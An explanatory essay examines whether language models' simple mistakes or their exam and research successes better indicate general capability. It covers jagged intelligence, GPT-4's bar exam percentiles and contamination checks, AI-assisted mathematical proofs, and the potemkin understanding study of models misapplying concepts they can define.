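# Do Simple Mistakes Outweigh Exam Success When Language Models Are Compared With Humans?

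## The two kinds of evidence and what they are evidence of

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. The strongest ones now also read images, write software and prove theorems. Companies, researchers and journalists routinely compare these models with people, using two kinds of evidence that seem to conflict: the models' successes on hard tasks and their failures on easy ones.

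According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Users of the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). The same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) presented a set of easy questions, some of which current models still get wrong. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from more than one company got it wrong.

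### Two inferences

People disagree about what such results show. Some treat exam scores and proofs as evidence of general capability, which is how well a system performs across many kinds of cognitive task, including tasks nobody prepared it for. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called ChatGPT "a better diagnostician than most doctors in the world". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that such claims rest on test scores rather than long observation in real settings.

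Other people infer from simple failures that the models have a real deficit, which their successes hide. A simple failure is a wrong answer to a question that most people without special training answer correctly. For example, when OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, Willison (2024) quoted the judgment that o3 still failed some very easy tasks, "indicating fundamental differences with human intelligence".

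Both inferences work fairly well for people. Someone who passes a law exam can usually also follow a recipe and count the mugs on a table, and an adult who cannot count the mugs is unlikely to be good at number theory. Both inferences rely on the fact that human abilities tend to be correlated. If abilities are less correlated in a language model, then exam success is weaker evidence of general capability, and a simple failure is weaker evidence of a general deficit, than they would be in a person. A critic who discounts exam scores for this reason has to discount simple failures too.

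Mitchell argues that exams written for people rest on unstated assumptions, for example that the candidate has not memorized large portions of the internet. Easy questions rest on assumptions too. We assume that a person who miscounts four mugs has trouble counting, because nothing else in the question is hard for a person. A model might get the same question wrong because it misjudges which mug a wisp of steam belongs to, even though it can count.

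### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "She put the kettle on the", the token "stove" might get 60 percent, "table" 10 percent, and "senator" almost nothing. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply.

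The probabilities come from training. Mitchell describes how a separate program goes through an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to give a higher probability to the word that came next. Further training turns this predictor of text into an assistant. Some of that training uses people's judgments of which reply is better. Metz (2026) explains in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* that the model also works through thousands of problems with checkable answers, a method that suits mathematics and programming better than philosophy or creative writing.

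Because tokens are drawn at random, the same prompt can get different answers. Researchers call each independent attempt at a prompt a rollout. If the right token at the decisive point in a reply has probability 0.8 and a wrong one has probability 0.2, about one rollout in five will get the wrong token, and the rest of the reply will build on it.

A setting called temperature, *T*, changes these probabilities. The software raises each one to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. At *T* = 0.5 the figures above become 0.64 and 0.04, which rescale to about 0.94 and 0.06, so the error occurs in roughly one of every seventeen rollouts. As *T* approaches zero, the software always picks the most probable token. That removes the error here, but it would produce the error every time if the wrong token had started at 0.6. How often a model fails a question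 therefore depends partly on temperature, which has nothing to do with what the model has learned.

Reasoning effort is another such setting. Current models can write out working before they give the visible answer, and the effort level controls how much they write. The working helps because each token becomes part of the input for the next step, so a model can use an intermediate result instead of reaching the answer in one go. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 29 tokens of working per question at low effort and 6,616 at high effort. A smaller Google model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, got 55 percent of single attempts right with no working and 84 percent at high effort. Because effort can change the score this much, a report that a model failed a question is hard to interpret without the effort level.

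### Scores, lapses and abilities

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score models. Examples include GSM8K, a collection of more than eight thousand grade-school word problems, and the bar exam when it is given to a model. A human baseline is the score of people who answer the same questions under stated conditions. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer the lead question in each group of their easy questions, with pen and paper but no calculator or web search. On the questions they kept, a single person was right 90.8 percent of the time. The conditions affect the score, since a calculator would presumably have prevented some mistakes.

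Asking a model the same question several times distinguishes two kinds of failure that look the same in a single answer. A lapse is a failure on a question that the model usually answers correctly, such as miscounting the mugs in one of six attempts. A systematic failure recurs on nearly every attempt at the same question or kind of question, such as miscounting the mugs all six times. Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times and sorted the failures in nearly this way, but their class of inconsistent prompts includes any with one to five correct answers, and one correct answer in six is too few to call the failures lapses. On their strictest score, which requires a model to be right every time, inconsistent prompts and prompts the model always failed each accounted for about half of the shortfall.

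A lapse is evidence that the model can do the task but does it unreliably. A systematic failure is much better evidence that the model lacks something the task requires, but it is not conclusive, because something about the test may interfere on every attempt.

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a system is able to do, from performance, which is what it does under particular test conditions. Performance can fall short of competence. In one of the human trials for *Humanity's First Exam*, three out of four people left out or added a letter when they listed the capital letters in a sentence, though presumably all of them knew what a capital letter was.

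Performance can also exceed competence. Mitchell describes a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. The network was more likely to label a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions in its training images. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data, can similarly inflate a language model's scores. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones.

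A score, good or bad, has to be combined with other evidence before it supports a claim about competence. Psychologists who study babies and animals have long had to do this. Mitchell discusses how to adapt their methods to AI in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). For a language model, the obvious controls are to reword the question, repeat it, and change the model's effort level.

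We excuse the people who miscopied the capital letters because we have other grounds for thinking they can read. With a model, the grounds for excusing a failure have to come from its successes on other versions of the task. Anyone who attributes every failure to performance rather than competence, without pointing to such successes, makes the claim of competence impossible to refute.

### Jaggedness

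Some people suspect that language models have more uneven abilities than humans do. This unevenness is now called jaggedness, and it means that success on one task predicts success on a similar task less well for a model than for a person.

The image of a jagged frontier began in a 2023 study of office work, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. About half did 18 tasks related to developing a new product. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more of the tasks, worked about a quarter faster and produced better solutions. The other half got a business problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Of the consultants without AI, 84 percent solved it, compared with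 71 percent of those with GPT-4 and 60 percent of those who also had the introduction. Tasks on either side of the frontier could look equally difficult to the consultants.

This experiment tested people who used a model, so it measures the model's own abilities only indirectly. The researchers deliberately chose a task that the model would fail, so the result shows that such tasks existed in ordinary consulting work in 2023, but not how common they were.

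In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, applied the word "jagged" to the models rather than the work, in a post about "jagged intelligence". His example was a question that leading models had just got wrong, whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. In *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) traces the exchange that followed. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, replied within three minutes with a link to it, and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have come across it. In April 2026 Metz described "jagged intelligence" as a term in wide use among the people who build AI and those who study its effects.

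In the post that Metz quotes, Karpathy also explained why the unevenness is surprising. In people, knowledge and problem-solving skills are "all highly correlated" and grow together from birth to adulthood. The term implies a comparison with people, because a model's profile looks jagged when we order tasks by how hard people find them.

The term leaves open where the unevenness comes from and whether it will last. In *Jagged Intelligence*, Karpathy thought the failures were "not fundamental issues" and expected more work on training to deal with them. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, took the opposite view in the fall of 2025. In a remark that Mitchell quotes, he said models generalize "dramatically worse than people" and called the problem very fundamental. There is some evidence for each view. Metz reports that many of the weaknesses people pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 have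 gone, so any single example is a poor basis for a lasting verdict. But new failures, such as the mug example, have replaced old ones like 9.11, and the claim that models' overall abilities are uneven holds as long as people keep finding replacements.

### Which humans?

"Capable relative to humans" can refer to at least three standards. One is the average person, as when Metz writes that an average, untrained person can solve every puzzle in the benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Another is an expert in each field, as when OpenAI reported that its models were approaching the quality of work by industry experts on certain tasks. The most demanding is everything that any person has managed to do. Altman's "most doctors" falls somewhere between an average person and a leading specialist.

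Whether a model outperforms humans can depend on which humans it is compared with. Imagine a model that knows more law, medicine and chemistry than the average adult, but less law than a good lawyer, less medicine than a good doctor and less chemistry than a good chemist. No single human meets the standard of being an expert in each field. Since the lawyer is probably not a chemist, the model may know more about the three fields combined than any living person.

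A system with a jagged profile can pass the hardest standard and still fail easier ones. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis went beyond what all people together had achieved in 167 years, yet a model can do worse than the average person on the mug problem. Each result covers only one problem. To compare models with people across the whole range of tasks, we would have to decide which tasks to count and how much weight to give each.

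Even "the average person" needs a definition, because the result of a comparison can depend on whether people answer alone or as a group. In the trials by Kelly and colleagues, one person working alone scored 90.8 percent. But the researchers had kept only the questions that at least three of the four people solved, so a majority vote of the four would have been right on all of them. A model that scored 95 percent on the same questions would do better than the single person but worse than the majority vote.

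The AI system being compared with humans can also vary. In The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy attributes part of the public disagreement to people having tried different products. Some tried the free version of ChatGPT, or its voice mode, and remember the silly mistakes. Others use the newest models for serious programming work. Both groups can report their experience accurately and still disagree about "AI" because they have compared different systems with the same humans.

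## What GPT-4's bar exam score measured

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, the test American law graduates take before they can practice. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put the score around the top 10 percent of test takers. GPT-3.5, the previous model, had scored around the bottom 10 percent. OpenAI gave results for more than thirty exams and contests, but the bar exam got the most attention.

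The Uniform Bar Exam, which many states share, has a maximum score of 400. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written work (six essays and two practical exercises). GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 points for multiple choice and 140 for the written half. Most states that use the exam set the pass mark at 270, which GPT-4 beat by 28 points. People have argued mainly about how its score compared with those of human candidates.

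### The comparison group

Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, could not find the source of GPT-4's reported 90th percentile in OpenAI's documentation. The organization that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. The researchers who ran the test for OpenAI said in a footnote that they used a percentile chart from a recent sitting. Illinois published such a chart for its February 2019 exam, which was similar to the Uniform Bar Exam, and it puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

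But most people who take the bar exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 repeaters and 284 first-time takers sat the exam. Repeaters also do worse. In February 2023, 35 percent of them passed, compared with 62 percent of first-time takers. Martínez therefore worked out where GPT-4's score would fall in other groups of test-takers.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
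|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July figures come from another Illinois chart. For first-time takers and for those who passed, Martínez had to estimate, because nobody publishes the full distribution of their scores. He assumed that first-timers' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 287.6. On that curve about 31 percent of first-timers score below 270 and fail, and 62 percent score below GPT-4. If we leave out the people who failed, GPT-4 did better than 31 of the remaining 69, or 45 percent. (Martínez's abstract gives 48 percent, which is the figure in his own table for a score of 300.)

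GPT-4's rank falls by half across the rows, even though its answers are the same in each. The right comparison group depends on what we want to know. In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez says that people who passed are the right group if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. He also acknowledges that a lawyer's exact score is a poor measure of how good a lawyer they are, because candidates gain nothing professionally from scoring far above the pass mark. The researchers who ran the original test reject the 68th percentile figure, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

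Martínez also checked the score itself by giving GPT-4 the multiple-choice questions again. It got 75.6 percent right, almost exactly the original 75.7 percent. Changing the temperature made no significant difference, but changing the wording of the prompt did. When he told the model only to answer the question, it got 70.9 percent right. When he added sample questions with worked answers and used the best settings, it got 79.5 percent. Among first-time takers, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles, a larger gap than the one between the February and July rows for the whole exam.

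He could not check the written half in the same way. Official graders use a detailed rubric and train on a shared set of practice essays. The lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays had no such rubric and instead compared the essays with good answers published by Maryland. At first they also knew which essays were GPT-4's, although independent lawyers who later graded samples blind gave scores at least as high. If the true score was only nine points lower, GPT-4's written work would drop from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers to the 24th, though it would still have passed the exam as a whole.

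### What an exam assumes about the people who take it

Suppose we settle on the 62nd percentile. We still have to decide what it tells us about anything other than the bar exam.

A person's exam score is evidence of their other abilities because human abilities are correlated. A single factor common to many kinds of cognitive test typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on any one of them. Exam scores are less reliable for predicting what people do outside exams, so even a human candidate's score is only a rough guide. If exam scores had a correlation of 0.3 with later job performance, for example, they would account for only 9 percent (0.3 squared) of the variation in performance.

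A correlation measured in one kind of thing also can't be assumed to hold in another. Height predicts weight fairly well among adults, but we couldn't use that relationship to estimate the weight of a ladder. To predict a model's other abilities from its bar exam score, we would need to know how those abilities correlate with bar exam scores in models.

The exam is also designed on the assumption that nobody has memorized a law library. Human candidates take it without books, and memorizing thousands of pages of law without understanding them would be very inefficient, so someone who can recall the right rule has usually learned how to use it. Martínez points out that GPT-4 was trained on so much text that it effectively took the exam with the books open. Researchers later tested directly whether models that can recall a rule can also use it, in a study of what they called potemkin understanding.

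Melanie Mitchell argues in The Yale Review that neither assumption is safe for today's models. She concludes that an exam that predicts a person's later success may not predict a model's. She also describes a school of thought that regards language models as a cultural technology, more like a library or a printing press than an individual mind. The fact that a law library contains the answers to most bar exam questions does not show that it could represent a client.

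OpenAI's own results give some support to Mitchell's view. GPT-4 scored in the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam, but only around the 54th on the writing part. It scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on a high school exam in English literature, and below the 5th in programming contests. On the bar exam, it did much better on multiple choice than on written work, although Martínez expects people's scores on the two halves to be highly correlated. One person could have a profile like this, and the doubts about the essay grading apply here too. But an employer who had seen only the bar exam result would have guessed most of the other results wrong.

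Another complaint is that the bar exam measures the wrong things. According to AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, such exams put too much weight on subject knowledge, where language models are strong, and too little on the skills lawyers use at work. This complaint applies to human candidates too, but for them we can rely on the correlation between knowing the law and being able to do the rest of the job.

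Ilya Sutskever has suggested one reason why that correlation might be weaker in models. In November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he and Dwarkesh Patel discussed why models do so well on hard tests yet make strange mistakes in ordinary use. Sutskever described two students who enter programming contests. One practices for 10,000 hours, works through all the problems and memorizes all the techniques. The other practices for 100 hours and also does well. Patel thought the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He said models are like the first student, only more so, because companies collect every contest problem they can find and then generate variations.

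Sutskever also suspects that companies take inspiration from well-known tests when choosing what to train a model on, because they want good results on release day. If so, a test can become a worse guide to general ability even if none of its questions leak.

This explanation does not fit the bar exam very well. OpenAI says it did not train GPT-4 specifically for the exams. It also tested a version of GPT-4 that had learned only to predict text and had not yet been trained as an assistant. That version averaged 73.7 percent on the multiple-choice sections, against 74.0 percent for the finished model, so the later training cannot be what made GPT-4 good at exams. Patel raised the possibility that predicting so much text is itself a kind of 10,000 hours of practice, with no extra training needed. Sutskever's comparison is an analogy, and its prediction that models will do worse on tasks unlike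 those they practiced has to be tested.

### How to detect contamination

GPT-4 might also have seen the exam questions in training. Only OpenAI can check this directly, by searching the training data. It stripped the spaces and symbols from the text, picked three random strings of 50 characters from each question, and counted the question as contaminated if any of the strings turned up in the training data. It found matches for 39 percent of the questions on the LSAT, the law school admission test, and for none on the bar exam.

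OpenAI then compared GPT-4's scores on contaminated and clean questions. On the LSAT, it got 64 percent of the contaminated questions right and 84 percent of the clean ones, the opposite of what we would expect if it had memorized the contaminated ones. Across all the exams, the difference was usually small and went in either direction, and OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect. But we would see the same pattern if the search couldn't reliably identify which questions GPT-4 had seen. OpenAI acknowledged that the search can miss a match because of a small change in wording. AI Snake Oil gives the example of a test problem that appears in the training data with different names and numbers.

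For the bar exam, AI Snake Oil inferred that OpenAI's collaborators had probably used a fresh exam. But Martínez says the multiple-choice questions were official ones that the examiners had released and anyone could buy. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a paper about training models for the same exam, notes that nobody outside OpenAI can verify the claim that there was no contamination.

Outsiders who know when a model's training data ends can use a different method, which is to compare its results on problems published before and after that date. GPT-4's data ended in September 2021, apart from a small amount of later material. Codeforces, a website for programming contests, has problems from both periods. The programmer Horace He tested GPT-4 on twenty of the site's easiest problems, and it solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. AI Snake Oil found that GPT-4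 could regularly solve easy problems published before September 5, 2021, but solved none published after September 12.

Twenty problems is a small sample, and the newer ones might have been harder. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test, with about 8,000 problems from Codeforces and 800 from Project Euler, a site for mathematical puzzles. They counted how often each problem's name appeared on GitHub, where programmers share code. If GPT-4 was recalling solutions, it should do better on problems that appear there often, but only among those from before September 2021.

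This pattern held after allowing for each problem's difficulty. On the older Codeforces problems, each step up a logarithmic scale of GitHub mentions raised the odds of GPT-4's program passing a test by 4.5 percent. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. On the older Project Euler problems, the increase was 48 percent. On the newer Codeforces problems, GitHub mentions made no difference. GPT-4 solved none of the more than seventy newer Project Euler problems.

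Roberts and colleagues cannot rule out that something else changed at the same time, but that change would have to explain why GitHub mentions mattered before September 2021 but not afterward. Contamination is the simplest explanation. Their results also show that GPT-4 did more than recall answers. Among the newer Codeforces problems, it did better on those that people find easier, which we would not expect from a system that could only look up answers.

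No one can do the same experiment on the bar exam, because its questions do not come with a long series of public dates. The programming results therefore give us reason to be suspicious about GPT-4's legal knowledge, but we cannot use them to lower its score by any particular amount.

### Theorems that nobody could have memorized

By late 2026, language models had answered some very hard questions whose answers were not yet written down anywhere, so contamination cannot explain all of their successes.

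In one problem, we join every pair of points in a set with a line and give each line one of *k* colors. If there are enough points, some triangle will have three sides of the same color however we choose the colors. The smallest number of points that guarantees this is a Ramsey number. For two colors it is six, because five points can still avoid such a triangle. When *k* is even, we can repeat the five-point arrangement to avoid one with 5^(*k*/2) points, so the Ramsey number grows at least exponentially with *k*. Mathematicians did not know whether it grew faster than every exponential. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a proof by its models that it does, along with solutions to nine other major problems. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, had once worked on the Ramsey problem. He writes in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that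 he had not necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime.

The Jacobian conjecture held that if a certain determinant, calculated from the derivatives of a polynomial map, is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map reverses the original. An AI model found a counterexample. According to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), this map was easy to check but very difficult to find among all the possibilities. In November, Rubinstein reported a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge had found with Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it.

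These proofs and counterexamples were new, so no model can have recalled them. Access to the mathematical literature does not explain them either, because mathematicians also have that access and none of them had found the map that refutes the Jacobian conjecture.

The theorems also fit poorly with Sutskever's comparison of models to a student who practices for 10,000 hours. Models do practice extensively on mathematical problems with checkable answers. But Sutskever expected the student to win contests and then have a disappointing career, and in mathematics the models' practice has carried over from contest problems to research, which corresponds to the student's career. Sutskever could reply that it has not carried over far beyond mathematics, but that is a narrower claim than the one he made.

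A model could still be recalling methods. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reported in May that models were mostly reusing techniques from existing literature. Gowers says experts are often amazed that a model has solved a problem, then find on closer inspection that its approach was not very novel. An expert with the right small hint could often have found it. He adds that when a model has an idea that looks deep, we cannot rule out that it came from an argument somewhere in the training data. But human mathematicians also reuse techniques all the time, and we still count their work as mathematics. The objection therefore limits how original we should think the models are, but it does not mean they produced the proofs from memory alone.

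### What models are good at within mathematics

Gowers noticed in August that almost all of the most famous results were examples or counterexamples. He doubts that models have a special ability to find these. He thinks it more likely that two broader advantages help them in many searches for examples: they can draw on a lot of mathematics, and they work fast enough to make many failed attempts.

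Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that finds a proof only once in a thousand attempts has a more than 99 percent chance of finding it within five thousand, and we hear about the attempt that worked.

But brute force has limits. If a proof takes twenty steps and there are ten options at each step, there are 10^20 paths to try. Someone who can tell at every step that eight of the ten options are hopeless has only about a million. Gowers calls this ability a "nose" and suspects that people still had more of it than models did. He bases this partly on his experience with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro, which often failed to answer his question but reported that it had reduced the problem to a narrower one. These reports sounded promising at first, but less so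 after five of them had brought no obvious progress. He suggests that models have trouble learning this skill because published proofs leave out the dead ends.

This is an informed impression, and Gowers says he has no scientific answer. He expected it to become outdated quickly. The Riemann proof that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified came three months later. It does not fit the pattern of examples and counterexamples, because the hypothesis is about infinitely many numbers and no single example could prove it. Gowers said in August that a proof as surprising to him as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would convince him that models had caught up. The problem asks how many points we can choose in a certain kind of grid without getting three in a line, and the solution used a method unlike anything he had thought of trying.

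### From mathematics to everything else

The theorems show that models have real mathematical ability, but they are much weaker evidence that this ability is part of a broad competence. People wanted to learn about that breadth from the bar exam, and some scholars have since cited exam results to claim that models have it.

Even within mathematics, models' ability seems uneven. Physics World quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom as saying that AI does "a lot better at certain types of maths than others". In *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, Vatter, a mathematics professor, compares models with his own students. He found that models which could solve problems that take people years of study also frequently stumbled on basic logic. He was writing about models from around 2025, and newer ones may well not make those particular mistakes. But if skill at one kind of mathematics is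 weak evidence of skill at another, it is even weaker evidence of skill at law or cooking.

However, Castelvecchi reports that many of the mathematical advances came from general-purpose models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, rather than from systems built only for mathematics. The same model that finds a proof can also draft a contract, which a chess program cannot do. This makes it more plausible that some of the ability is shared between tasks, but we would have to test the other tasks separately to find out how much.

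Those tests would also have to account for the conditions under which models prove theorems. A mathematician can run a model thousands of times, discard the failed proofs and check the successful one line by line, if necessary with a program such as Lean. Someone who asks a model whether their landlord can keep the deposit usually gets one answer and has no easy way to check it.

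## Whether models can use what they can explain

A lawyer who can state the rule on security deposits can usually tell a tenant whether the landlord may keep theirs. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether the same is true of language models by asking them to define concepts and then use them. The models often misused concepts they had just defined correctly. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

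### Why a short test works for people

Exams contain only a tiny share of the questions someone could ask about a subject, but we trust them because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose some people think the middle line has eight syllables, others think any three-line poem counts, and nobody makes any other mistake. We can then find out who knows the real rule with one question. We ask whether a poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables is a haiku, and only those who know the rule say no.

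Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that takes any relevant text and returns 1 if the text fits the concept and 0 if it does not. Let *c* be the correct interpretation, and let *H* be the set of all interpretations that people might have. They define a keystone as a minimal set of questions *S* such that any *f* in *H* that agrees with *c* on every question in *S* must equal *c*.

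Let *M* be the set of interpretations that models might have. If every interpretation in *M* is also in *H*, a keystone for people is also a keystone for models. But *M* could include an interpretation that no person has, such as the correct rule plus the belief that every poem about autumn leaves is a haiku. A model with that interpretation would pass our test and then accept a five-line poem about autumn leaves as a haiku. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, where *f* agrees with *c* on the whole keystone but differs from *c* elsewhere.

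Exam scores are still somewhat informative even if models have potemkin understanding. A model that gets 95 percent on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95 percent on another sample of the same kind. But we can't infer from its score how well it will do on other kinds of tasks, which are usually the ones we care about.

The formal argument doesn't allow for lapses because it assumes that *f* gives one fixed answer for each text, whereas models and tired people can answer differently each time. Taken literally, it implies that anyone who makes a single mistake doesn't understand haikus, a standard hardly anyone would meet. It makes more sense to ask how often models misuse a concept they can define, and whether people who define it equally well misuse it less.

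### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, such as haiku and analogy. Nine came from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. The other eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue something because of what one has already spent on it. The researchers used definitions as the keystone test of understanding, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what it is. The models got 94.2 percent of the definitions right.

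If a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could use the concept in three tasks. In the classification task, the model had to say whether an example fit the concept. Some of the literary examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended, which made it less likely that the models had already seen them. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples, and psychologists labeled posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. In the generation task, the model had to produce an example that met extra conditions, such as using dialogue and including the word "gravity". In the editing task, it had to change an example so that it fit the concept or stopped fitting it, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

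The models failed 40 percent of the generation tasks and 40 percent of the editing tasks. They misclassified about 27 percent of the examples in the classification tasks, which the researchers report as 0.55 because they doubled the error rate so that random guessing would score 1.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to write in that scheme, it used words that did not rhyme, and when the researchers asked whether they rhymed, it said they did not. A person who could explain the scheme and tell that the words did not rhyme would have chosen a different word.

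A possible reason is that GPT-4o had to commit to each word as it wrote. A poet can replace a word that doesn't work before anyone sees the poem, and so can a model that writes out its working first. If that is the reason, GPT-4o had the concept of a rhyme but couldn't check its draft before answering.

Failure rates also differed widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o failed 78 percent of the generation tasks in game theory, but only 25 percent of those on literary techniques and 18 percent of those on psychological biases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none of the generation tasks on biases. Each model gave only one answer per concept, so each percentage is based on about ten answers, and we cannot tell which failures were lapses.

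### Checking a model against its own answers

Researchers can also look for contradictions, so they don't have to grade every answer themselves. Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. Then, in a separate query, they showed each model its own answers and asked whether they fit the concept. If a model offers two words as a slant rhyme (a near rhyme, such as "shape" and "keep") and later denies that they are one, it was wrong at least once.

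On average, the models contradicted themselves on 11 percent of their own examples. The rate was 32 percent for GPT-4o and less than 2 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its working before it answers. In game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent about half the time, as random guessing would be.

The researchers conclude that models have conflicting versions of the same concept. This explanation fits GPT-4o but not DeepSeek-R1. R1 contradicted itself on only about 2 percent of its own examples but misclassified almost a quarter of the researchers'. Either R1 was consistently wrong, or the examples it made up were easier to judge.

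A broader version of the check started with questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. When a model got one right, the researchers had it write five related questions, answer them, and then rewrite each answer to include a subtle error. They then asked the model to grade the answers. About 31 percent of the time, it passed an answer that was supposed to be wrong or failed one that was supposed to be right.

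For example, Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person at a family reunion tells another that "my dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers". It answered that the two were third cousins. This is right, because the brothers' parents are great-great-grandparents of both. But Claude disagreed with this answer when grading it.

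The researchers call the result a lower bound on potemkin understanding. When the grade and the answer disagree, one of them must be wrong, so every disagreement reveals a mistake, and mistakes that the grader misses are not counted. This reasoning works for the 31 percent, but not for the reported 0.62, which is again doubled. The reasoning also treats every mistake as a misunderstanding. Many people who know what a second cousin is would lose track of the relationships in the family reunion example, and finding a subtle error planted in an answer is harder than knowing the concept.

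### How well would people do?

Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks. They say their tasks are not too hard for humans and give examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make. But they selected those examples to make that point, so we don't know how often people would fail.

People can often explain a concept better than they can apply it. Students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. One of the generation tasks, from game theory, asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs, all different, with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player could do better without another doing worse. Someone who fully understands that definition could still get a number in the table wrong.

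This is a problem for the formal argument as well as for the numbers. A definition is a keystone only if everyone who can give it can also use the concept. If some people can define a concept but not use it, then a model that does the same is making a mistake people also make, and giving the definition is not an adequate test of understanding for people or models.

The researchers acknowledge that one definition may not be enough. We might want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times before believing they understand it. They therefore simulated a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and found that it improved the models' later performance only modestly. But to count as understanding a concept here, a model had to get ten further questions right. A model with an independent 90 percent chance of answering each question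 correctly would get all ten right only 35 percent of the time.

The grading is also open to question. The researchers graded the definitions and much of the literary work themselves. If they were more generous with definitions than with poems, the gap between explaining a concept and using it would look larger than it is. They labeled the Reddit posts by the majority view of three psychologists. In one post, a 19-year-old man worries about how secretive his girlfriend is with her phone, and the psychologists had to decide whether he showed naive cynicism, the tendency to assume that other people have selfish motives. Experts could reasonably disagree. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed from these labels on 41 percent of the posts, but were wrong on only 9 percent of the game theory examples, where the answer follows from the numbers.

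I would therefore not take 27 or 40 percent as the rate at which these models lacked a concept they could define. The rhyme example and the self-contradictions are harder to explain away, and they show that a good definition from a 2024 model was weaker evidence that it had the concept than the same definition from a student.

All of these models date from early 2025 or before. Mollick (2026), who tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its November release, says in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". The mug question suggests that some simple errors remain. But if Mollick is mostly right, a gap between what newer models can explain and what they can do is more likely to appear in long, open-ended work than in rhymes.

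### From benchmark scores to office work

Epoch AI, a group that researches trends in AI, looked for such a gap in its own work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its employees do (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model got a workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

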